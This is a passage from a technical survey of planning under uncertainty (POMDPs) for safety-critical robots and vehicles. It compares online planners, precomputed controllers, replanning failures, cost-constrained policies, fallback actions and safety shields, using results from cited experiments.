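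Jin and colleagues also tested their planner on RockSample(15,15), where gathering information is essential. They added a reward for reducing uncertainty, and the planner scored 16.82, taking 4.2 milliseconds per decision. POMCGS scored about the same, 16.28, after six hours of preparation. If the two results are comparable, the break-even point rises from 7,200 decisions to about five million. But the comparison is rough. DESPOT scored 13.36 in Jin and colleagues' test and 18.32 in You and colleagues', which suggests that the set-ups differed.

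### Skipping some of the planning

Another way to save time is to plan less often. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) presents a method that runs while a machine carries out its current action. The method tries to prove that one action will be best next for every observation in a chosen set, such as the four most likely ones. If the proof succeeds and the real observation is in the set, the machine takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it replans.

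The proof uses bounds on the value of each possible next action. Planning without some of the observations gives a lower bound, because using them can't make the best plan worse. Planning as if the machine will know the true state at some steps gives an upper bound. Both bounds are easier to compute than the full tree because they leave out many observation branches.

Since the next belief is still unknown, the bounds have to cover every allowed observation. The program divides the smallest positive probability of any allowed observation, in any state the machine could have reached, by the largest. It multiplies the lower bounds by this ratio and divides the upper bounds by it. Suppose the lower bound for action A is 10 and the upper bound for action B is 8. With a ratio of 0.9, they become 9 and 8.9, so A is the better choice and the machine can skip replanning. With a ratio of 0.8, they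 become 8 and 10, so either action could be better. Each further step adds another ratio to the calculation, and the bounds soon become too wide to justify skipping many steps in a row.

In a simulated tunnel, the method skipped replanning at 24 per cent of steps. The average return over 100 runs was 231.3, against 235.7 with replanning at every step, and Kong and Indelman attribute the difference to chance. With exact bounds, the theorem guarantees the same action that replanning would have chosen, so skipping it should not reduce the return. The program estimates the bounds from samples, however, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

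"Safe" in the paper's title refers to this match between the actions. If replanning would have produced an action with a high expected reward and a small risk of disaster, the machine takes the same risk when it skips replanning.

Similar bounds can also shorten planning. The program starts with a tree that ignores all observations and adds observation branches only until one action is clearly best. In a ten-step navigation task, this reduced the running time from 345.9 to 20.7 seconds, while the average return fell only from 12.64 to 12.50.

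### Looking thousands of steps ahead

Existing online planners tend to do poorly if they have to look more than about 15 steps ahead, according to *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper's planner, ROP-RAS3, searches over whole paths instead of single steps. It draws a possible current state from the belief and picks a useful destination, such as the goal or a landmark that would reveal the robot's position. A motion planner that can compute tens of thousands of paths per second then finds an obstacle-free route from that state to the destination, and ROP-RAS3 treats this route as a single action in its search tree. One version picks the goal more often when the belief is certain and landmarks more often when it isn't.

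Liang and colleagues tested ROP-RAS3 on a maze that takes at least 100 steps to cross, with one second of planning time. It reached the goal in 90 per cent of 30 runs. POMCP never did, even when it could use the same kind of paths as ROP-RAS3. Following such paths without planning for uncertainty succeeded in at most half of the runs.

In the hardest task used to test ROP-RAS3, a robot arm has to fetch a can from the back of a crowded shelf and place it on the shelf above, which can take up to 3,000 steps. ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 70 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 10 per cent for the best alternatives. With so few runs, its true success rate could be from about 50 to 85 per cent. Each round of planning took 8.9 seconds on average, which may be acceptable for an arm that can stop and wait, but an aircraft in flight can't do that.

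The method requires designers to specify which destinations are useful, and its objective penalizes departures from the suggested paths, so the planner's best solution can differ from the true optimum. But the synthesis tools of the previous section couldn't handle the shelf task in its original form, because they work only with finitely many states and the task has 35 continuous dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten cells would give 10³⁵ states.

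### Average times and missed deadlines

An average planning time doesn't show whether a planner will always finish in time. Suppose a planner takes 14 milliseconds on average, but one decision in 100,000 takes a full second. That decision raises the average by only 0.01 milliseconds, but a car making ten decisions per second would go a full second without a new plan about once every 2.8 hours. Jin and colleagues report average planning times but not the worst case.

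Many planners can stop their search when a time limit expires, but the limit has to leave time for the belief update, prediction and interruptions by other programs on the same computer. Guaranteeing a deadline requires an upper bound on the total decision time on the actual hardware. This bound is much easier to establish for a controller, because its update takes constant time.

If a search runs out of time, the machine can take the best action found so far, but that action can be very poor. When Hoerger and colleagues cut POMCP's planning time from 0.05 to 0.01 seconds on the two-rover task, its average reward fell from −9.7 to −588.3. The average reward of DESPOT, which always has a default policy to fall back on, fell only from 17.8 to 10.4. The machine could instead switch to a prepared emergency action such as braking, but engineers would have to check that this action is safe in every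 situation where the planner might be late.

In *Energy Efficient Execution of POMDP Policies*, Grześ, Poupart and colleagues (2014) tested POMDP policies on a Nexus 4 phone. Their model, for an app that helps people with dementia find their way, had 2,880 states, 6 actions and 72 observations. When the app had to make eight decisions per second, only the finite-state controller met the 0.125-second deadline.

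Two of the alternatives in this test were precomputed policies that had to update a belief on the phone and then compare 27 vectors, and another ran on a remote server. None was an online planner. An online planner with an exact belief would have to do the same update and then search for an action, so it would probably have been even slower on this phone.

### What a decision costs in battery power

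Energy can be a safety issue too, since the app can't help someone who is lost if the phone's battery is empty. Grześ and colleagues ran each policy for three hours and measured how long the battery took to lose 1 per cent of its charge. The figures for one decision per second come from a conference presentation of the work, *Energy Efficient Execution of POMDP Policies* (Grześ, Poupart and colleagues, 2015):

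| What the phone was running | Minutes per 1 per cent of charge |
|---|---|
| Operating system only | 6.74 |
| Policy that always gives the same action | 5.82 |
| Finite-state controller with 87 nodes | 5.71 |
| Policy on a remote server | 5.52 |
| Policy with 27 vectors and a belief update | 4.10 |
| Similar policy in a factored form | 3.91 |

At these rates, a full battery would last 9.5 hours with the controller and 6.8 hours with the 27 vectors. The controller and the policy that always gives the same action differed by less than the measurement error, so the lookups used almost no energy. The remote server came close to the controller, but it works only where the phone has a connection.

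The Nexus 4 is an old phone, so the absolute numbers are out of date. But the ranking is likely to hold on newer devices, because a belief update takes many more operations than a table lookup. The energy use of the new online planners is harder to estimate, since neither Hoerger and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report measuring it.

*Controller Compilation and Compression for Resource Constrained Applications* (Grześ, Poupart and Hoey) describes how to build such a controller from a policy that another solver has already computed. The program follows this policy for D steps and records the policy's action after every possible sequence of observations. It merges any two branches of the resulting tree that prescribe the same actions to the depth recorded for both. It then removes any node that another node matches or beats in every state.

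The controller takes the same actions as the original policy for at least D steps. Grześ and colleagues prove in the journal version that merging therefore loses at most γᴰ × (Rmax − Rmin) ÷ (1 − γ) in value, where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 31 steps, this bound is about a fifth of the largest possible difference between two policies, which is a weak guarantee. But the program can compute the controller's exact value by solving linear equations, much as a model checker does for safety.

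On the version of RockSample with 12,545 states, SARSOP produced a policy with 12,561 vectors, so choosing an action could take up to 158 million multiplications. The compiled controller has only 204 nodes, and its value of 21.58 is slightly higher than SARSOP's guaranteed 21.50. It is also close to the 21.37 that Ross and colleagues reported for an online search with one second per action on a problem of the same size. Preparing the controller took about 3.3 hours, including the time to compute SARSOP's policy.

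The 87-node controller for the phone took about 3.4 hours to prepare. Compared with the 27-vector policy, it saves about 4.1 per cent of a battery charge per hour of use.

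## Experiments on replanning that fails during execution

Replanning fails during execution when an online planner finds no acceptable plan in the middle of a run. DESPOT and POMCP always return some action, so experiments on this failure need planners with an explicit limit on risk or cost.

### How a machine runs out of plans

Some actions can't be undone. A robot that rolls down a ramp too steep to climb can no longer use any plan that starts from the top. Such actions are especially risky if the planner left some observations out of its search. For example, if the search didn't include the possibility that the door at the bottom is closed, the planner may send the robot down without checking for another way out.

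A short planning horizon can have the same result. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its planner searches only one second ahead, it covers only the next 20 metres, so when a wall first appears in the search, the car can no longer stop in time. Replanning can also fail because earlier actions used too much of a limited resource. If a rover is allowed 10 units of energy and uses 6 on the way out, it has no acceptable plan left when every route back needs 5.

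If replanning fails while a machine is moving, the machine has only the actions it was built with, whereas people can respond to a failure of offline synthesis by adding a sensor, fitting better brakes or choosing an easier task.

Probability thresholds complicate the comparison. Suppose the probability of staying safe must exceed 0.9, and the first sensor reading is good 90 per cent of the time. The best policy stays safe with probability 0.99 after a good reading and 0.5 after a bad one. The overall probability is 0.941, so a controller that follows this policy passes the check before deployment. After a bad reading, an online planner that reapplies the threshold reports a failure, while the controller carries on. The machine is in equal danger either way, and the planner's warning helps only if something useful can be done in response.

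### Planning for only some of the observations

*Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) presents a planner that limits the probability that replanning fails. A valid plan passes only through safe beliefs and reaches a goal belief within a fixed number of steps. A belief is safe if it assigns the unsafe states a total probability below a small tolerance δ₂. A goal belief is a safe belief that also assigns the goal states a probability above 1 − δ₁.

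A full conditional plan gives an action for every sequence of observations that could occur. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) describes an earlier offline method by the same researchers that computes such plans. The number of sequences makes this difficult. With 30 possible observations at each step, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences of length ten.

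A partial conditional plan covers only some of the observations at each step. The online planner builds and uses one as follows:

1. A constraint solver looks for a single sequence of actions and observations that reaches a goal belief through safe beliefs. It tries short sequences first.
2. The program computes the probability of meeting an observation that the plan doesn't cover. While this is above a bound chosen by the user, it draws another observation at random, with likely ones drawn more often, and plans for that one too.
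3. If it can't find a plan for the added observation, it rejects the action that led there and asks the solver for a different sequence.
4. It checks that every observation still left out would lead to a safe belief.
5. The robot follows the plan until it reaches a goal belief or receives an observation outside the plan. In the second case, the program plans again from the current belief.

If the bound is zero, this procedure produces a full conditional plan. Kong and Indelman's method for skipping replanning also selects a set of observations and replans when an observation falls outside it, but its guarantee is about expected reward.

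### Why the bound limits failures

Let ρ be the replanning probability, meaning the probability that a run leaves the plan. If the plan takes action a in belief b, then:

ρ(plan) = Σ Pr(z | b, a) × ρ(plan after z) + Σ Pr(z | b, a)

The first sum runs over the observations z that the plan covers, and the second over those it doesn't. At the last step, only the second sum remains.

The probability of a replanning failure is at most ρ. Wang and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of the plan. At the last step, every covered observation leads to a goal belief, so a failure can occur only after an uncovered observation. The failure probability is therefore at most the total probability of the uncovered observations, which is ρ.

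Suppose the claim holds for plans with k − 1 steps, and consider a plan with k steps. The failure probability is at most the ρ of the remaining plan after a covered observation, and at most 1 after an uncovered one. Weighting these bounds by the observation probabilities and summing them gives the formula for ρ, so the claim also holds for k steps.

The ramp makes a two-step example. In step one, the robot rolls down and its sensor reports on the door. In step two, it drives through, pressing a button first if the door is closed. Suppose the user sets a bound of 0.2. A plan that covers only an open door has a replanning probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, where 0.1 is the chance that the wheels slip in the doorway. This is too high, so the program adds the closed door:

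| Reading at the door | Probability | Replanning probability afterwards | Contribution to ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.80 | 0.10 (wheels slip) | 0.08 |
| closed | 0.15 | 0.20 (button doesn't work) | 0.03 |
| no reading | 0.05 | 1 (not covered) | 0.05 |
| total | 1 | | 0.16 |

The new plan meets the bound. If the robot can always try again after slipping, but the other two problems leave it stranded, the actual failure probability is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, half of ρ. The program can't use this lower number, because finding out which uncovered observations the robot can't recover from would require planning for all of them.

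The program saves work by passing one branch's unused allowance to the others. The open-door branch has a replanning probability of 0.1, although the bound permits 0.2. The other readings can therefore average 0.6, since 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. In tests with four obstacles and bounds of 0.1 to 0.3, passing on the allowance made planning two to five times as fast.

The guarantee holds for the whole run, including any later replanning. A run that never leaves the first plan ends in a goal belief, so even if every attempt to replan failed, at most a fraction ρ of runs would fail. The user knows this bound before the robot moves, unlike with DESPOT or POMCP. The guarantee depends on the model's probabilities, as a verified controller's does.

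### Results in a simulated kitchen

In the main experiment, a robot had to pick up a cup in a kitchen divided into 36 regions, without hitting obstacles whose positions it didn't know. It could move or look in four directions and grasp with either hand. With seven obstacles, the model has about 300 million states. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 30 steps per plan and 1,800 seconds of computing, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

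The offline method could handle at most four obstacles within the time limit. With four obstacles and a bound of 0.1, the online planner was about five times as fast. With five, the offline method timed out and the online planner took around nine minutes. At a bound of 0.9, the online planner could handle seven. Nine minutes over at most 30 steps averages at least 18 seconds per step, so this planner suits robots that can stand still while it computes.

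All these runs succeeded, even at a bound of 0.9, which guarantees only a 10 per cent chance of success. The robot could always go back the way it came, so replanning never failed. Wang and colleagues then disabled the command to move north, so a robot that went south into a region with obstacles on the other three sides was stuck. They tested this version with up to four obstacles, because the offline method couldn't solve problems with more for comparison.

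The success rate stayed above one minus the bound in every test, as the theorem requires. At a bound of 0.9, it was at least 70 per cent. The bound is loose because it counts every uncovered observation as a failure. But a failure rate of up to 30 per cent is far too high for most safety-critical tasks. The full offline plans succeeded every time. Users who need a low failure rate have to set a low bound, which requires much of the computation that partial plans otherwise avoid.

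Replanning is easy in Tag, where a robot chases a target that moves away from it through 29 locations. The offline method timed out there too, while the online planner needed about 40 seconds in total at a bound of 0.1, less than a second per step. These times are uncertain because Wang, Newaz and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives*, repeat this result but also report an average of 658 seconds for the same planner at a bound of 0.4, which should be easier, and don't explain the difference. Storing plans and reusing them when the same belief recurred cut the 658 seconds to 254.

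### A physical robot at two bounds

Wang and colleagues also tried the planner on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had to collect a can from a table while avoiding a wet-floor sign and a file cabinet, and it could move only west, east and south. A camera system tracked the objects. They estimated the camera system's error rates from 100 detections and the robot's movement failures from 100 commands.

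At a bound of 0.9, the robot saw no obstacle to the south and went that way. It ended up between the two obstacles and a wall, a situation its plan didn't cover, and replanning failed. At a bound of 0.1, the robot received the same reading but went west to gather more information. It then detected an obstacle to the south and moved west again. From there the way south looked clear, and the robot could still have gone west if it had been blocked. It went south, reached the table and picked up the can.

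The trial shows how a lower bound makes the planner account for a trap before entering it. The trial doesn't give a failure rate for the physical robot.

### Whether the robot stays safe after a failure

Wang and colleagues claim that the robot still satisfies the safety requirement when replanning fails, but the check in step 4 supports this only for the belief immediately after the unexpected observation. That is enough in the kitchen, where the obstacles are things like chairs and a robot that stops stays safe. It is not enough where a stopped robot can become unsafe later. For example, a car boxed in on a railway crossing would pass the same check as long as the train hadn't arrived.

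To protect the machine for longer, the program would have to check that some prepared action, such as stopping, keeps the risk low at every later step from each of these beliefs. This takes more computation, but much less than finding a plan that also reaches the goal. A shield applies a similar test to every action.

The safety requirement is also weaker than threshold safety. Wang, Newaz and colleagues point out that it limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step, but not the probability of entering one during the run. With a tolerance of 1 per cent and 30 steps, the total risk could be nearly 30 per cent. An engineer can fix this by making unsafe states inescapable in the model, so that the belief at the last step includes all earlier accidents.

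This requirement becomes stricter if the robot has a sensor that detects every collision. After a collision signal, the belief would assign probability 1 to the unsafe states and fail the check. The program would therefore reject any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, while a robot without the sensor could take the same action.

### When the new plan contradicts the old one

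Replanning can also go wrong because of how the cost limit is defined. Solving a constrained POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best policy at the start of a task may be unacceptable a step later, even if everything happens as the model predicts.

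In one example, a rover can drive through tunnel A, which has the higher reward, or tunnel B, which has no rocks. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause damage with a cost of 10. The expected cost must not exceed 5. Before the rover enters, a sensor reports whether tunnel A is rocky, with 80 per cent accuracy.

If the sensor reports rocks, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A is 8. If it reports none, the expected cost is 2. Both reports are equally likely, so the average expected cost is 5 and the policy "always take tunnel A" meets the limit. But in half of all runs, the rover enters tunnel A when its expected cost is 8, although tunnel B is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

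If the rover replans after a report of rocks, it still has its full limit of 5. Tunnel A is now unacceptable, so the new plan uses tunnel B. In a simplified version of the task, the original policy earned an average reward of 12.00, and committing to tunnel B from the start would have earned 10. Replanning earned only 6.12, because the planner chose its first step to suit a plan that it later abandoned. If tunnel A were the only way out, replanning would have found no acceptable plan.

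The remedy is to apply the limit after every possible history. Ho and colleagues keep track of a remaining allowance d, which starts at the original limit and changes as follows:

dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) ÷ γ

Here C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected cost of the action just taken. The expected future cost must not exceed d in any situation the policy can reach. If the limit is 5, the first action costs 2 and the discount factor is 0.95, the remaining allowance is (5 − 2)/0.95 ≈ 3.16. Dividing by γ is necessary because later costs count less toward the original limit.

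Under this rule, the rover can't plan to enter tunnel A after a report of rocks, since 8 is more than 5. If a plan satisfies the rule at the start, the rest of the plan still satisfies it after each step, so a planner that keeps the old plan always has an acceptable option. If tunnel A is the only way out and the rover has to leave, no policy satisfies the rule, and the planner can reject the task before the rover sets off. Wang and colleagues' limits on individual beliefs have the same advantage, because a good outcome in one branch can't offset a bad one in another.

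Ho and colleagues tested the rule with ARCS, an offline algorithm. They compared ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm for ordinary constrained POMDPs, which they ran both with and without replanning. A violation means the remaining allowance fell below zero.

| Problem | CGCP: violations, reward | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
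| RockSample(4,4) | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| RockSample(5,7) | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| RockSample(7,8) | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
| Larger tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

Ho and colleagues write that replanning lowers the violation rate, but on RockSample(4,4) the rate rose from 51 to 78 per cent. The replanning version had 300 seconds for each decision, far more time than most machines would have. ARCS never violated the rule, though it earned much less reward on some problems. Its results show that the rule works when an algorithm computes the whole policy in advance. An online planner that samples observations could apply the same rule and still miss a branch that violates it.

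ARCS uses a precomputed policy that minimizes cost beyond the part of the tree it has searched. It accepts a branch only if it can show that the remaining allowance covers this policy's cost indefinitely. For example, if the policy costs at most 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.95, an allowance of 2 is enough. The test is conservative, so ARCS may search forever on some problems even though a suitable policy exists.

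### Keeping a way out

Control engineers call a planner recursively feasible if finding an acceptable plan now guarantees that it will find one at the next step. Several 2026 papers prove this property, each under conditions that a designer has to check.

In *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026), a vehicle must identify the real target among several candidates, and its plan contains a route for each. After every step, the planner subtracts the cost so far from the budget. If the budget is 20 and the first step costs 3, the rest of each route costs at most 17, so the old routes remain acceptable. The proof requires that the list of candidates never grows, so it doesn't cover a vehicle that rules out a target and later has to reconsider it. The vehicle must also end up where the plan expected, since the old routes continue from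 there.

*Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for a planner that limits the probability of breaking a constraint. The proof extends the old plan by one step with a simple rule-based fallback action and assumes this action satisfies all the constraints. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the fallback action, which engineers have to verify separately.

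A plan that is safe for a few seconds doesn't by itself provide a fallback for when replanning fails. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), which simulates several candidate policies in parallel during execution, explicitly distinguishes temporary safety from lasting safety. A simulation without a violation certifies the policy only until the end of the simulated period, and the next search may still find no safe policy. Braking can give a lasting guarantee if it ends in a state where the machine can safely remain. The proof assumes that the constraints don't change, so it covers a stopped car only if nothing can drive into it.

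*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) specifies what a robot should do when its planner finds no admissible action:

1. Brake to a stop, using a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. Reverse to the last position where an acceptable action existed.
3. Search again with more candidate actions and a shorter horizon.
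4. Ask a human to take over by remote control.

Stopping comes first because the other steps take time and may fail. The paper also requires developers to report both the robot's collision rate and how often it uses each step, since a robot that constantly stops could avoid collisions without being useful. Wang and colleagues report how often the robot reached its goal in their tests, but they do not separately report collisions that occurred after replanning failed.

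Fallbacks are harder to guarantee when a machine is running out of a resource. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) describes a robot in a mine with 14 per cent of its battery left and signs that could mean either a gas leak or a fire. It can use 6 per cent either to run a test that identifies the problem or to open ventilation doors so that the same exit route works in both cases.

Suppose leaving takes 7 per cent of the battery after the test and 5 per cent after opening the doors. The first option then takes 13 per cent in total and the second takes 11. Doing both would take at least 17, more than the robot has. Below 11 per cent, neither option is certain to work, so the robot has to act before its battery gets that low. Guo and Wang give a formula that computes this minimum exactly if actions don't have random outcomes. For noisy problems, their planner estimates the minimum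 and switches to a certified fallback when the remaining resources get too low.

The planner was tested on simulated computer-system failures and on a damaged robot in a grid, with a limit of 10 per cent on the failure rate under the worst fault. The full planner stayed within the limit and took 0.33 milliseconds per decision on average. Without the certified fallback, the worst-case failure rate rose to between 36 and 63 per cent. Without the check on remaining resources, that rate exceeded 25 per cent in the tests where the robot or computer system could suddenly lose resources.

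A planner based on the recursive constraints of Ho and colleagues also stayed within the limit. In one of the four test settings, it was the strongest competitor to do so, scoring only 0.007 below Guo and Wang's planner on their measure of success. Both benchmarks are small and abstract, and Guo and Wang's planner relies on estimated failure probabilities. If it finds neither an acceptable plan nor a certified fallback, it takes the least risky option available, even if that option's risk is well above the limit.

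## Experiments combining a precomputed safety check with online planning

To prevent replanning failures, engineers can combine an online planner with a precomputed safety check called a shield. Before deployment, a program computes the set of situations from which some policy can still guarantee safety. During execution, the shield blocks any action that could take the machine outside this set. The planner looks for the best of the remaining actions and doesn't have to prove that they are safe.

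### Winning regions

Most shields for POMDPs are designed for almost-sure reach-avoid objectives. Whether such an objective can be achieved depends only on the support of the belief, which is the set of states that are still possible. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* defines a support as winning if some policy achieves the objective from it. A winning region is a set of winning supports.

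Even a very unlikely disaster violates this objective, so exact probabilities don't matter for safety. They don't matter for reaching the goal either, because a machine that always has some route to the goal inside the region can keep trying until it succeeds. Lowering a move's success rate from 0.9 to 0.5 slows the machine but doesn't change the region.

The shield allows an action if every support that could follow it is in the region. In a properly computed region, every support has at least one allowed action, so a machine that starts inside always has an allowed next action, as long as the model is correct. If the machine would start outside the region, the engineers find out before deployment.

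The shield's drawback is its caution. In the earlier example of a road that is 99 per cent likely to be clear, the shield forbids going ahead as long as there is any chance that the road is blocked. If the vehicle's sensor sometimes reports a clear road as blocked and a blocked road as clear, no number of "clear" readings can rule out a blocked road.

A shield for a probability threshold would be less strict but harder to define. If the total risk must stay below 1 per cent, the machine can take an action with a risk of 0.8 per cent once but not twice. Whether the shield should allow the action therefore depends on the risks the machine has already taken and will take later. Junges and colleagues note that a largest winning region exists for objectives with probability 1 but not for thresholds.

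### Computing the region

One of the models that Junges and colleagues test has only 65 states but about 3 × 10¹⁷ supports, far too many to examine one by one. They instead use a constraint solver to look for policies that need no memory. Whenever the solver finds one, the program treats the supports from which that policy wins as additional goals and searches again.

A small maze shows why this helps. Three of its cells look the same to the robot, but it has to go south in the middle one, towards the goal, and north in the outer two. No memoryless policy wins from the outer cells, because a policy that goes north there also goes north in the middle cell. But the solver can find a policy that wins from the corridor to the north. It then only has to find a way from the outer cells into the corridor, where the robot switches to the policy already found.

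On one core of a laptop, the program took 30 seconds to find a region of about 4 × 10¹⁴ supports for the 65-state model. A model with 13,021 states took 745 seconds. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so the program can store such regions compactly by recording only the largest supports. A standard model checker working on the supports finished only 3 of the 12 test models within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

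On the 65-state model, the program took less than a second when it stopped as soon as it found a policy for the starting position, but the resulting region was about 84,000 times smaller. A shield based on this smaller region is just as safe but blocks many harmless actions.

### Two ways to shield POMCP

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng add such a shield to POMCP, which represents its belief by sampled states called particles. In their example, a robot has to cross a six-by-six grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Walls with doors divide the grid into four rooms. Each move takes the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The reward is 1,000 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step and −5 for hitting an obstacle.

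The fifth cell of the top row contains an obstacle. After one move east, the robot could be in the second or third cell. A second move east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth, so the shield blocks that move. Unshielded POMCP moved east and hit the obstacle. The expected penalty for this risk is at most 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as the penalty for one extra step, so a planner that maximises reward gains little by avoiding it.

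The shield can work at two points:

1. **At the root.** Before the search starts, the program simulates each action once from every particle and groups the results by observation. If any group is outside the winning region, it removes the action.
2. **During simulation.** The program checks every simulated step in the same way. If a step leads outside the region, it removes the action that caused it from that part of the tree.

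If the shield checks actions only at the root of the search tree, the simulations can still pass through obstacles further along, so the planner may head for a route that the shield will block later.

### Splitting a model into rooms

Computing a region for the whole model can take too long, so Sheng, Parker and Feng also compute one for each room. They start with the room that contains the goal. In neighbouring rooms, the target is a doorway cell from which the robot can safely continue. The program works backwards from room to room and recomputes a room's region whenever it finds new safe exits.

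The combined region can be too small. In one layout, a robot has just entered a room and can't safely go east or south. It can go back west and try again until a two-cell move carries it past the dangerous spot, which will eventually happen. The whole-model computation classifies the robot's position as safe, but the room-by-room computation does not, because each room would count as safe only if the other already did. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also builds shields from parts, for machines that learn by trial and error.

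### Results with and without a shield

Sheng, Parker and Feng tested all four variants with 40,000 simulations per step, 10,000 starting particles and ten runs per problem. The table gives the average reward, with the search time per step in brackets. A dash means the program couldn't compute the region within an hour.

| Problem (states) | Bad states per run, no shield | No shield | Whole model, root | Whole model, simulation | Rooms, root | Rooms, simulation |
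|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 6 (37) | 1.0 | 978.9 (0.09 s) | 929.9 (0.12 s) | 968.1 (0.20 s) | 921.7 (0.12 s) | 968.7 (0.16 s) |
| Obstacle 8 (65) | 2.0 | 972.0 (0.14 s) | 977.1 (0.16 s) | 980.1 (0.19 s) | 962.9 (0.16 s) | 979.8 (0.21 s) |
| Obstacle 9 (82) | 1.9 | 974.0 (0.13 s) | 944.0 (0.18 s) | 962.0 (0.32 s) | 939.3 (0.18 s) | 964.0 (0.28 s) |
| Refuel 6,8 (272) | 20.4 | 861.4 (0.84 s) | 795.9 (0.14 s) | 939.9 (0.53 s) | 912.8 (0.14 s) | 917.8 (0.53 s) |
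| Refuel 9,6 (470) | 40.0 | 741.9 (1.19 s) | −261.6 (1.36 s) | 904.5 (0.81 s) | −259.6 (1.41 s) | 760.8 (0.81 s) |
| Refuel 12,8 (1,081) | 192.1 | −199.0 (1.54 s) | – | – | −248.4 (1.15 s) | 933.6 (0.62 s) |
| Rocks 6,3 (4,157) | 0.7 | 1,001.1 (0.16 s) | 492.6 (0.33 s) | 1,020.9 (0.36 s) | 840.6 (0.32 s) | 1,062.3 (0.32 s) |
| Rocks 8,4 (37,000) | 0.5 | 1,013.3 (0.54 s) | – | – | 406.6 (0.99 s) | 1,091.5 (0.73 s) |
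| Rocks 9,6 (1.2 million) | 1.9 | 1,008.0 (0.87 s) | – | – | −119.0 (1.33 s) | 540.4 (1.40 s) |

None of the 300 shielded runs entered a bad state. The evidence about any one problem is weak, since each entry has only ten runs and a failure rate of 25 per cent would still produce ten clean runs about 6 per cent of the time. The evidence from all 300 runs together is stronger.

Checking safety during simulation gave higher reward than checking only at the root in all 15 comparisons. It also beat unshielded POMCP in 10 of 15, so the safety check often did not reduce reward. Search time more than doubled on some small problems, although Sheng, Parker and Feng call the effect negligible. On Refuel, search time fell in eight of ten cases because the shield removed parts of the tree, but it rose on Refuel 9,6 with checks only at the root.

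A shielded planner can handle much larger models than a precomputed controller and still pursue reward, but it does not make decisions in constant time. A late decision need not be dangerous, because the machine can take any allowed action while it waits. When Junges and colleagues let a shielded robot choose randomly among the allowed actions, it never entered a bad state and always reached its target, though only after many steps.

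### Staying safe without arriving

A shield alone doesn't guarantee that the machine reaches its goal, because the machine could move around inside the region forever. The theorem that Junges and colleagues prove therefore also requires the machine to keep trying every allowed action in any support that keeps recurring. Random choice satisfies this condition, but POMCP always takes the action with the best estimate. Sheng, Parker and Feng treat staying inside the region as sufficient for both parts of the objective.

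On Refuel 9,6, applying the safety check at the root of the search tree gave an average reward of −261.6. Reaching the target earns 1,000, so most of those runs probably ended before the robot got there. This suggests that checking at the root does not guarantee that the robot eventually arrives. Taking a random allowed action now and then would restore that guarantee but slow the robot down.

### When the particles miss a state

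The theorem about shields assumes that every state the robot could be in is known, but POMCP has only a sample of those states, called particles. If all the particles are in the second cell of the grid's top row, moving east seems safe, even though the robot could be in the third cell and hit the obstacle. A set of 10,000 independent particles has a 37 per cent chance of missing a state whose probability is 1 in 10,000.

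Missing states can only make the shield too permissive, because any subset of a winning support is also winning. The risk is greatest after a surprising observation, when few particles remain. Even when the particles cover every possible state, the check at the root can miss an outcome because it simulates each action only once per particle. For example, with ten particles in the third cell, there is an 11 per cent chance that none of them moves two cells.

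Sheng, Parker and Feng acknowledge that particles can miss unsafe states, and rely on having enough particles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) instead tracks the exact support, which is the set of all states the machine could be in. After each action, the program lists every state the machine could have reached from any state in the old support, then removes those that contradict the observation. It needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

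Tracking the exact support seems feasible even for the largest model in the table. At one bit per state, the support takes 150 kilobytes, and an update involves at most about 18 million transitions, usually far fewer. The program that computes the region needs a list of possible transitions anyway. The planner could still estimate rewards with particles, because it carries out only the action at the root. But noisy sensors can make the exact support large, which makes the shield more cautious.

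### Moving obstacles

A region computed in advance can't account for pedestrians whose paths are unknown. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore compute a new region at every step. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps. The program draws a circle around each predicted position, sized according to recent prediction errors. In their example, the radius is the largest of the last 30 errors. The program then works backwards from the third step, keeping only the supports that avoid all the circles and have an action leading to other acceptable supports.

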